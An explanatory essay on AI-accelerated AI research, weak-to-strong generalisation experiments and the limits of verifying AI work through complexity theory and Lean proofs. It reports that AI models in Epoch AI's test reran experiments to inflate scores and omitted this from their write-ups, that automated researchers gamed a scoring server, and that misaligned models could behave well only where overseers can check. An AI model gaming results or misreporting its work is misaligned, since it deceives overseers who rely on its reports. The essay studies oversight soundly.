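METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how far this has gone at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Over 11 weeks in 2026, it examined internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated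 that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

These numbers are uncertain. Lorica notes that the rate of progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

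Another indication comes from the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was worth as much as before, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could accomplish, though some of his colleagues disagree. A simple calculation shows why eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. If coding takes up 60% of a project and becomes eight times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes only

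1 / (0.4 + 0.6/8) ≈ 2.1

times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project could not become more than 2.5 times faster.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for how much it slowed down training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Two newer models could not fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data.

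The two investigations are compatible. METR measured the progress of a company in which people still choose the questions and interpret the results, while Epoch AI left both to the models. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. One test involving a single invention is also weak evidence about other kinds of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly distinguishes narrow tasks with easily verified results, where agents have made progress, from research in general.

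METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

In Epoch AI's test, the models also misreported their results. Both reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would make a method look better, although their reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate the scores. If a useless method's results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of such a model's research carefully, which would use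 up some of the time the model saves.

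## Strong students of weak teachers

When there is no answer key or unit tests to check a model's output, the only available judge may be less able than the model. Researchers can imitate this situation by using a small language model as the teacher and a large one as the student. The student often ends up better than its teacher, which it could not do by copying alone. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

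### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran the experiment at OpenAI (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it further for a particular purpose) on correct labels for a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. This model, the teacher, then labelled new examples, some of them wrongly. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy's score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

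Their measure of success, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that is no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as a student trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1. Because PGR is a share of the gap, it doesn't show how large the gap is. A teacher at 78, a student at 79.2 and a ceiling of 80 also give 0.6.

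The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers. Larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share. Students there recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

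The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. Of the three tasks, it is the closest to how people supervise AI systems in practice. Strong students ended up only slightly more accurate than their weak teachers, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results, though no method worked in every setting. On the language tasks, they added a term to the loss function that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. In chess, results improved when the small model taught a medium-sized one, which then taught a larger one. In reward modelling, neither plain fine-tuning nor this chain of teachers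 did well, but first training the student on the text of the conversations, without ratings, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A teacher might label film reviews as positive or negative and get one in five wrong, with no pattern that the student can easily detect. The student could reproduce those mistakes only by memorising them one by one. The rule "enthusiastic reviews are positive" is much easier to learn, because the student learned to recognise enthusiasm during pretraining. A student that follows this rule disagrees with the teacher on exactly the reviews that the teacher mislabelled.

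If the teacher's mistakes are all on sarcastic reviews, the student can fit every label by learning to take sarcasm literally, and it may well do so because that rule is simple. A teacher's errors therefore do less harm when they follow no pattern the student can easily learn, even though a trained model makes the same errors every time it sees the same inputs.

Burns and colleagues found signs of both effects. Students reproduced some of their teachers' mistakes, but larger students reproduced fewer, despite having more capacity to memorise them. Longer training increased the copying. In reward modelling, when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the teacher's labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. On the language tasks, stopping training at the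 best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

Another of their tests supports the idea that weak labels bring out something the student already has. They trained a very simple classifier on the large model's internal activations, using correct labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the large model on the weak labels and then trained the same kind of classifier, accuracy rose to 78%, so training on faulty labels had made the right distinction easier to find inside the model. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

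### A theory of corrected mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student must correct some of its teacher's errors. The wrongly labelled examples must have enough correctly labelled *neighbours* (similar examples, such as two paraphrases of the same review), and the student must usually give neighbours the same label. A student that copied one of the teacher's errors would then also get many of that example's neighbours wrong, and those mistakes would conflict with the teacher's correct labels.

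For examples whose true label is the same, let α be the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half. Let d be the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher, and u the share of examples on which the student treats some neighbours differently. Under some further conditions,

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αu/(1 − 2α).

The number c measures how well the neighbourhoods connect. Any sufficiently large set of examples that both teacher and student get right must have neighbours among the teacher's mistakes. If the set contains half of the examples the teacher labelled correctly, its neighbours must include a fraction greater than c/2 of the teacher's mistakes.

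Take a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time and a student that disagrees with it 20% of the time. Without any further assumptions, the student's error could be as high as 40%, since it might disagree only where the teacher was right. If c is 0.9 and the student always treats neighbours alike, the bound is

0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.13,

so the student must be better than its teacher.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a crude teacher. It labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student was wrong at most 4% of the time across five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student was wrong 35% of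 the time in its worst run. The estimated c was 0.85 for negative reviews and only 0.50 for positive ones, so the theory correctly indicated where the student would improve.

The student also did much better than chance on reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. A student that only counted words could have learned the teacher's rule exactly, without improving on it. This was one small test, and estimating c required knowing which of the teacher's labels were wrong.

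### How much pretraining matters

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with partly pretrained students to test whether the student's advantage comes from pretraining. The students were 154 saved versions of Pythia and 317 of OLMo, two models with about seven billion parameters each, and every version came from a different point in its model's pretraining. The teachers were much smaller models from the same families, and the task was to judge which answers were more helpful or more harmless.

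Students from the first 15 or so Pythia versions did not beat their teacher. Later students did, by a margin that grew with pretraining before levelling off. Students also tended to do better when a simple classifier could more easily read the right distinction from their internal activations. This is what one would expect if weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has.

Their mathematical account concerns a much simpler learner that has to find one hidden direction in high-dimensional data. If it starts from a random direction, it learns almost nothing about a hard concept from the available examples, even with correct labels. Pretraining gives it a starting direction close to the right one, and training on weak labels then moves it closer until the teacher's bias stops it. Their bound on the remaining error includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ bounds the teacher's bias and μ measures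 how strongly training pulls the learner towards the right direction. Halving φ reduces this term to a quarter, but more training does not remove it. In their simulations, very long training even moved the learner back towards the teacher's level.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar result for small neural networks. Pretraining narrows the student's search for a useful feature, and the teacher's labels then let it find the feature itself. The student keeps most of what it had learned about other tasks, and the teacher's error again limits its accuracy. Awano and Suzuki also proved that ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can make the network forget features similar to the one it is learning. The two methods also used different inputs, so this comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

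### Does the student need an advantage?

Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential for language models but accept that in some simpler problems a student can beat its teacher without it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) goes further and gives the student no advantage over its teacher. Both are linear regressions with the same inputs, and both fit their training data exactly by the same rule. The only difference is that the teacher learns from noisy measurements and the student learns from the teacher's predictions. The student can still do better than the teacher if it trains on the right number of examples.

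For example, suppose a teacher predicts house prices from ten measurements, of which only three matter. Noise has put an error in each of its ten coefficients, and each error adds 1 to its total squared error, for a total of 10. If the three useful measurements also vary the most between houses, a student trained on a few of the teacher's predictions may roughly learn the teacher's coefficients for those three and leave the other seven near zero. In the ideal case, it would copy only the three errors in the useful coefficients, so its total squared error would be 3. With too few examples, it would not learn the useful coefficients either, and with ten or more, it could recover the teacher's formula exactly, including all ten errors.

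The useful number of examples therefore lies in a middle range. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated this range for certain kinds of data and found that it can split in two. They point to a large 2025 study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's gain. The mechanism may matter in practice, but the proof covers much simpler learners than language models. It also concerns a student that filters out its teacher's noise, which is a smaller achievement than drawing on abilities the teacher lacks.

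### The most accurate teacher may not be the best

A teacher's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness if the student filters out some kinds of error and inherits others. For example, a developer could use valuations from either of two surveyors to train a pricing model that sees only a house's size and location. One surveyor overvalues large houses. The other makes bigger mistakes overall, but they depend on the weather on the day of the visit. The model would learn the first surveyor's bias, while the second surveyor's errors would largely average out, so the less accurate surveyor may be the better teacher.

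*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proved that this problem is general for linear students. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error differs because the teachers' larger errors follow a pattern it can represent in only one of the situations.

Comparing where teachers disagree is not enough to tell whether a student is better than its teacher. Li and Cai constructed two cases with the same inputs, teachers' labels and resulting students, but different correct answers. A student of the first teacher does better than that teacher in one case and worse in the other. The best weight to give the first teacher when combining the two also changes, from 5/8 to 3/8. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these cases, so somebody has to supply correct labels. The number needed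 depends on how many differences between the candidate teachers remain unresolved, which can be far smaller than the complexity of the student.

### A chess model that outplays its sources

A student can also learn from many weak teachers at once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess. Three networks were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. None received the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The researchers measured each network's strength in 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

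The first two networks reached ratings of about 1500 on Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point lead has an expected score of about 0.95, so the network that learned from players rated up to 1000 should easily beat even the best of those players.

This happened only when the researchers set the *temperature* close to zero. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move about as often as the people in its data did, so it makes their blunders about as often. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, a perfect imitator at this temperature cannot beat the best of its sources. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always plays its most likely move, which works like a majority vote of the players.

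The players' errors have to differ because, as with voting among a model's own answers, a mistake that most players share would win the vote. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its data. Most of the other networks' improvement came from avoiding serious mistakes in a small share of positions.

### Critiques and comparisons

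A weak teacher can criticise answers instead of providing them. A person who can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution ignores negative numbers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which then revised them. The strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions.

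Much of the larger gain may come simply from having a second try. Accuracy on the instruction test rose to 68.3% even with critiques chosen because they had turned right answers into wrong ones.

They then trained strong models to answer as if they had already received a helpful critique. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on the instruction test, and from 38.2% to 42.7% for a smaller model on another set of science questions. The second result is less convincing because it was the best of ten training rounds, measured on only 121 test questions, and accuracy had fallen back to 39.3% by the last round. The method also keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so someone still has to know the right answers, even though the critic doesn't.

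Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by using the difference between two weak models. Their student has eight billion parameters, and the others have 4 billion and 0.6 billion. In the simplest version, the target probability of each possible next word is proportional to

P_student × P_4B / P_0.6B,

where P_student comes from the student before this training. Suppose the student gives two possible next steps in a proof probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The 4-billion model gives them 0.5 each, and the smallest model gives 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.375 and 1, so the target probabilities are about 0.27 and 0.73. None of the three models preferred the second step, but the larger of the two weak models liked it more than the smaller one did, and the method assumes that a still better model would like it more again.

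The student's average on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the two weak models scored 14.9% and 1.7%. Its programming average rose from 57.6% to 58.8%. Yu and colleagues report a much larger gain in mathematics with another pair of models. The small teacher in that pair had already been trained with reinforcement learning and scored 48.8%, so it was smaller than the student but not weaker.

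### Automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to have AI systems find better methods of weak-to-strong training. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both were open models from the Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

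They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run its own experiments, share findings and code with the others, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents had worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation, or $22 per agent-hour. The result shows that this kind of search has become cheap, but not that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour, because the agents had far more working time than the two people did.

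In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result. The agents were also less effective when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it.

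Several of the agents' methods use the strong model to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One looks inside the strong model for a pattern that behaves like a judgement of which answer is better, and gives more weight to labels that agree with it (PGR 0.93). Another estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and combines its label with the strong model's initial prediction (0.78). A third, based on epiplexity, softens labels that are hard for the strong model to learn (0.62). The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the task, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

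The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test data. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, and results on other tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging mathematical answers and computer programs, adjusting only their settings. The best one reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in programming. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for programs.

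In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the method gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one that had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that had scored 0.97. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's opinions properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They may be right, but the trial still provides no evidence that the agents' methods work on larger models.

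### Human overseers

In all these experiments, the weak teacher stands in for a person supervising a more capable system. The comparison depends on the ability already being latent in the student. Many of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used probably appeared in some form in the student's pretraining text, written by people who could do them. A future model may have abilities that no person has ever demonstrated, which could be harder to bring out. As a partial test, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, teach newer models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The students did much better than AlexNet, so the latent knowledge does not have to come from human examples of the task. But weak labels cannot bring out knowledge the student lacks, as the early versions of Pythia showed.

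The students in the experiments are also not especially good at imitating their teachers. A language model trained on large amounts of human writing is very good at predicting what people will say. If people supervise it, giving the answer a person would give may be at least as easy to learn as giving the right answer, and the human answer fits the labels better wherever people are wrong. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

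A student working against its teacher would be a harder case. The teachers in these experiments make mistakes, but the students have no known reason to exploit those mistakes. A system with its own goals could give good answers where it expected the overseer to notice bad ones, and pursue those goals elsewhere. Jin and colleagues mention a related 2025 result by Yang and colleagues, in which strong models behaved as intended on questions the weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others. High accuracy on the overseer's own examples is therefore weak evidence that a system's goals are reliable.

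Finally, PGR requires correct answers, both to score the teacher and student and to train the model that sets the ceiling. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they set aside their largest model and about half the language tasks until later. The automated researchers depended on a server that held the answers. An overseer judging work beyond human ability would see only that the student disagreed with the teacher, not whether the student had corrected a mistake or made one. Overseers could measure PGR on problems whose answers they know and hope that the method also works on the rest, but the method that succeeded in mathematics did harm in programming, which is a reason not to assume this.

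## What a weaker party can check

An overseer who does not know the right answer may still be able to check someone else's. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051 can try dividing by each prime in turn, and will succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. If checking were always this much easier than finding, a weak overseer could leave the finding to a strong system and just check the results.

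The difference in difficulty between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, judged it practically impossible to find the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes, though checking them takes a split second. But the difficulty of finding factors depends on what the searcher knows. Anyone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can factor it mentally, because that equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This trick doesn't help when the two factors are far apart, but that doesn't rule out a better one.

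### The class NP

Computer scientists make the comparison exact with the class *NP*. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. More precisely, there must be a checking program V and a polynomial p such that, for every question x of length n,

the answer is yes ⇔ V(x, w) accepts for some w of at most p(n) symbols,

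and V always finishes within p(n) steps. Polynomials such as n³ grow far more slowly than exponentials such as 2ⁿ. "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is a question of this kind, and 83 is a witness.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Without the list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

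The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a witness. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem asks whether the two classes are the same. It was still open on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. But AI has come closer than many expected. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had each just released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as an easier problem to try first.

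Most experts believe that P and NP differ. A proof that they do would show that some questions with quickly checkable answers are hard to answer, at least in the worst case. It would not show that checking is easier than finding in general, and it would not cover questions outside NP, whose answers may be hard to check as well.

A "yes" answer can have a witness, a piece of evidence that is easy to check, even when a "no" answer to the same question would not. Tan discusses programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. If the formula has 100 true-or-false variables, one assignment that makes it true is enough to prove that the answer is "yes". There is no such simple evidence for a "no", because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, assignments to rule out. The program can record a proof for a simpler program to check, but such proofs can be extremely long.

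### Interactive proofs

A verifier who can ask questions can check more than one who only reads evidence. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with limited time exchanges messages with a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. An interactive proof must have *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and *soundness*, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement except with a small probability.

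For example, suppose a prover claims that two friendship networks, A and B, have different structures, so that no renaming of the people in A would turn it into B. A renaming that did so would be a witness that the networks have the same structure. No equally simple witness shows that they differ, but the verifier can test the claim as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
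2. The verifier gives everyone in the chosen network a new name at random, and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which network it came from.

If the networks differ in structure, a powerful prover can compare the scrambled network with both and always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the scrambled network is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A lying prover passes k rounds with probability (1/2)^k, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. The verifier never has to work out whether the networks differ, but it must keep its coin tosses secret in this protocol. More generally, if a prover could predict all of a verifier's questions, interaction would not extend what the verifier can check beyond NP.

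In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that

IP = PSPACE.

IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by an interactive proof. It equals PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more, such as whether White can force a win on an n × n chessboard if the rules limit the length of the game. In principle, then, a club player with an ordinary computer could confirm that White has a forced win without understanding any of the moves.

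The method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values over the four possible cases gives the number of cases in which the statement is true, which is three. Suppose a lying prover says there are four. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct formula is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the prover has to send a formula whose values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1.

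The verifier now picks a random value for x, say 5. The correct formula gives 6 and the false one gives 11, so the liar has to send a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The values of the correct formula, 5 − 4y, add up to 6, so the liar sends 5 + y instead. The verifier then picks y = 3 and calculates 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 from the original expression. The liar's formula gives 8, which exposes the lie.

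Two different formulas of this simple kind agree for at most one value, so the liar escapes only if the verifier happens to pick that value. If the verifier chooses from about a million values (the real protocol uses arithmetic modulo a large prime), the liar's chance over both rounds is at most about one in 500,000. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds instead of 10³⁰ additions.

The honest prover has a much harder job, because answering such questions about chess requires calculating exact sums over an astronomical number of positions. An engine that only plays superbly can't do that, so it couldn't prove its claim this way even if the claim were true. Proposals for AI debate use the form of an interactive proof, but their provers have the same limitation as this engine.

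### Proofs that nobody has understood

Mathematics has a more practical check, the formal proof, which Hales (2026) defines in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as a proof checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 an AI system from Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

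Anthropic's system wrote it in Lean, a language and program for formal proofs. A Lean proof counts only if a small component called the *kernel* accepts it. A formal proof is a very long witness, and the kernel can be small because it only checks whether each step follows a rule. For example, one rule lets a proof conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A clerk could check each use of this rule by comparing symbols, without knowing what A and B mean. Lean's rules are more elaborate, but they can also be checked without understanding what the statements mean. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* contrasts such checkers, which should be small, simple and readable, with the programs that find proofs, which are often "large and ugly".

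On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers, some with Lean proofs. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this conjecture for many years but couldn't read the paper without help from AI. Lean's kernel could still check the Lean proof, because checking a step doesn't require understanding why it is a good idea.

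The kernel must be sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Rejecting some valid proofs would be a nuisance but not a danger. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes a bug that let the kernel accept a false proof in July 2026. The developers soon fixed it. An independent checker had also missed the false proof, because of a bug of its own. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this. A search with an AI system had found other mistakes in the kernel, and the independent checker caught all of them.

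Lean's developers have since added a checker that comes with its own formal proof of consistency, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the software that turns the checker into a running program could still make the checker go wrong, so Lean also has a version of the checker in a different programming language. People can therefore rely on a checker written by AI for much the same reason they can rely on a theorem proved by AI.

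### Saying what was meant

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. A Lean version that covers all natural numbers is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

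People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If someone typed "n < 0" instead of "n ≥ 3", the statement would be true only because no natural number is below 0. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and a careless reader might take that for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so. Some statements are also long. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Lecture notes from MIT (2026)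 use the term *specification risk* for the risk that a formal statement doesn't say what was intended, and leave it to the human to check.

People handled verification well for the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. The Lean proof has 17 million lines, but experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Volunteers compiled the code, used two tools to confirm that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and ran several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release.

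Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, and it still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses two days after the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because it passes Lean's check is basically an appeal to authority. He is right that the check is no substitute for understanding, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it, and most authorities don't allow that.

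### Where checking is no easier

Suppose a consultant advises a company to sell its shipping business. The directors will see the result only years later, and they will never see what would have happened if they had kept the business. If the company prospers, that may be luck. To judge the advice beforehand, the directors would have to understand the market about as well as the consultant does.

Research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, is also hard to check. A student who follows a supervisor's advice and has no results after three years can't easily tell whether the problem was the topic or the work. Long-run effects are hard to check even when the question is clear. If a food additive causes disease after 20 years, a two-year trial won't reveal it.

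Hidden flaws are also difficult because their absence is hard to prove. Breaking into a program proves that it has a security hole, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack. It can be easier to write secure code than to check someone else's, because programmers can keep to techniques they understand when writing their own code, while reviewers have to deal with whatever they receive.

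### Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He thinks people get this impression from problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. For instance, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Deciding whether it ever stops means settling Goldbach's conjecture.

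Even 8051 can illustrate Wentworth's side. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but someone given only the product may have to factor it to be sure it has exactly two. If the maker also supplies the primes, checking is easy again. The disagreement depends a great deal on whether overseers can insist on this kind of help.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends his argument to everyday life. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so companies have little reason to remove them. Even a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was the best for him would not help, because he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he values. This is the same specification risk,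 but without a vetted library of definitions. He expects AI safety research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed flaws.

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, is more optimistic about delegation. He points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replies that checking is easier only because nobody expects reviewers and investigators to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that threat either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to delegate work to AI.

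Whether an imperfect check is enough depends on how much damage one missed violation can do. Suppose an auditor catches each false invoice with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. A clerk who submits ten has only about a 3% chance of getting them all through. But a single false invoice large enough to bankrupt the company has a 70% chance of getting through.

Christiano also thinks an overseer can send back anything too hard to check. Many websites similarly refuse raw HTML, which can hide harmful code, and accept only a simpler format. Wentworth worries about an adversary who looks for work that only seems easy to check. Christiano replies that someone else could then point out the flaw, and that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike makes the same argument about bugs. As evidence, Christiano cites contests in which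 programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the results he had looked at, laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

Wentworth objects that people would rarely notice the cases that contradict this, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano suggests looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and looking in fields like computer security, where an actual attack can settle the argument. This is a sensible test, and the results could count against him. But confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none remain. When the critic stops reporting flaws, the overseer still has to know whether the critic was able to find any remaining ones and willing to report them.

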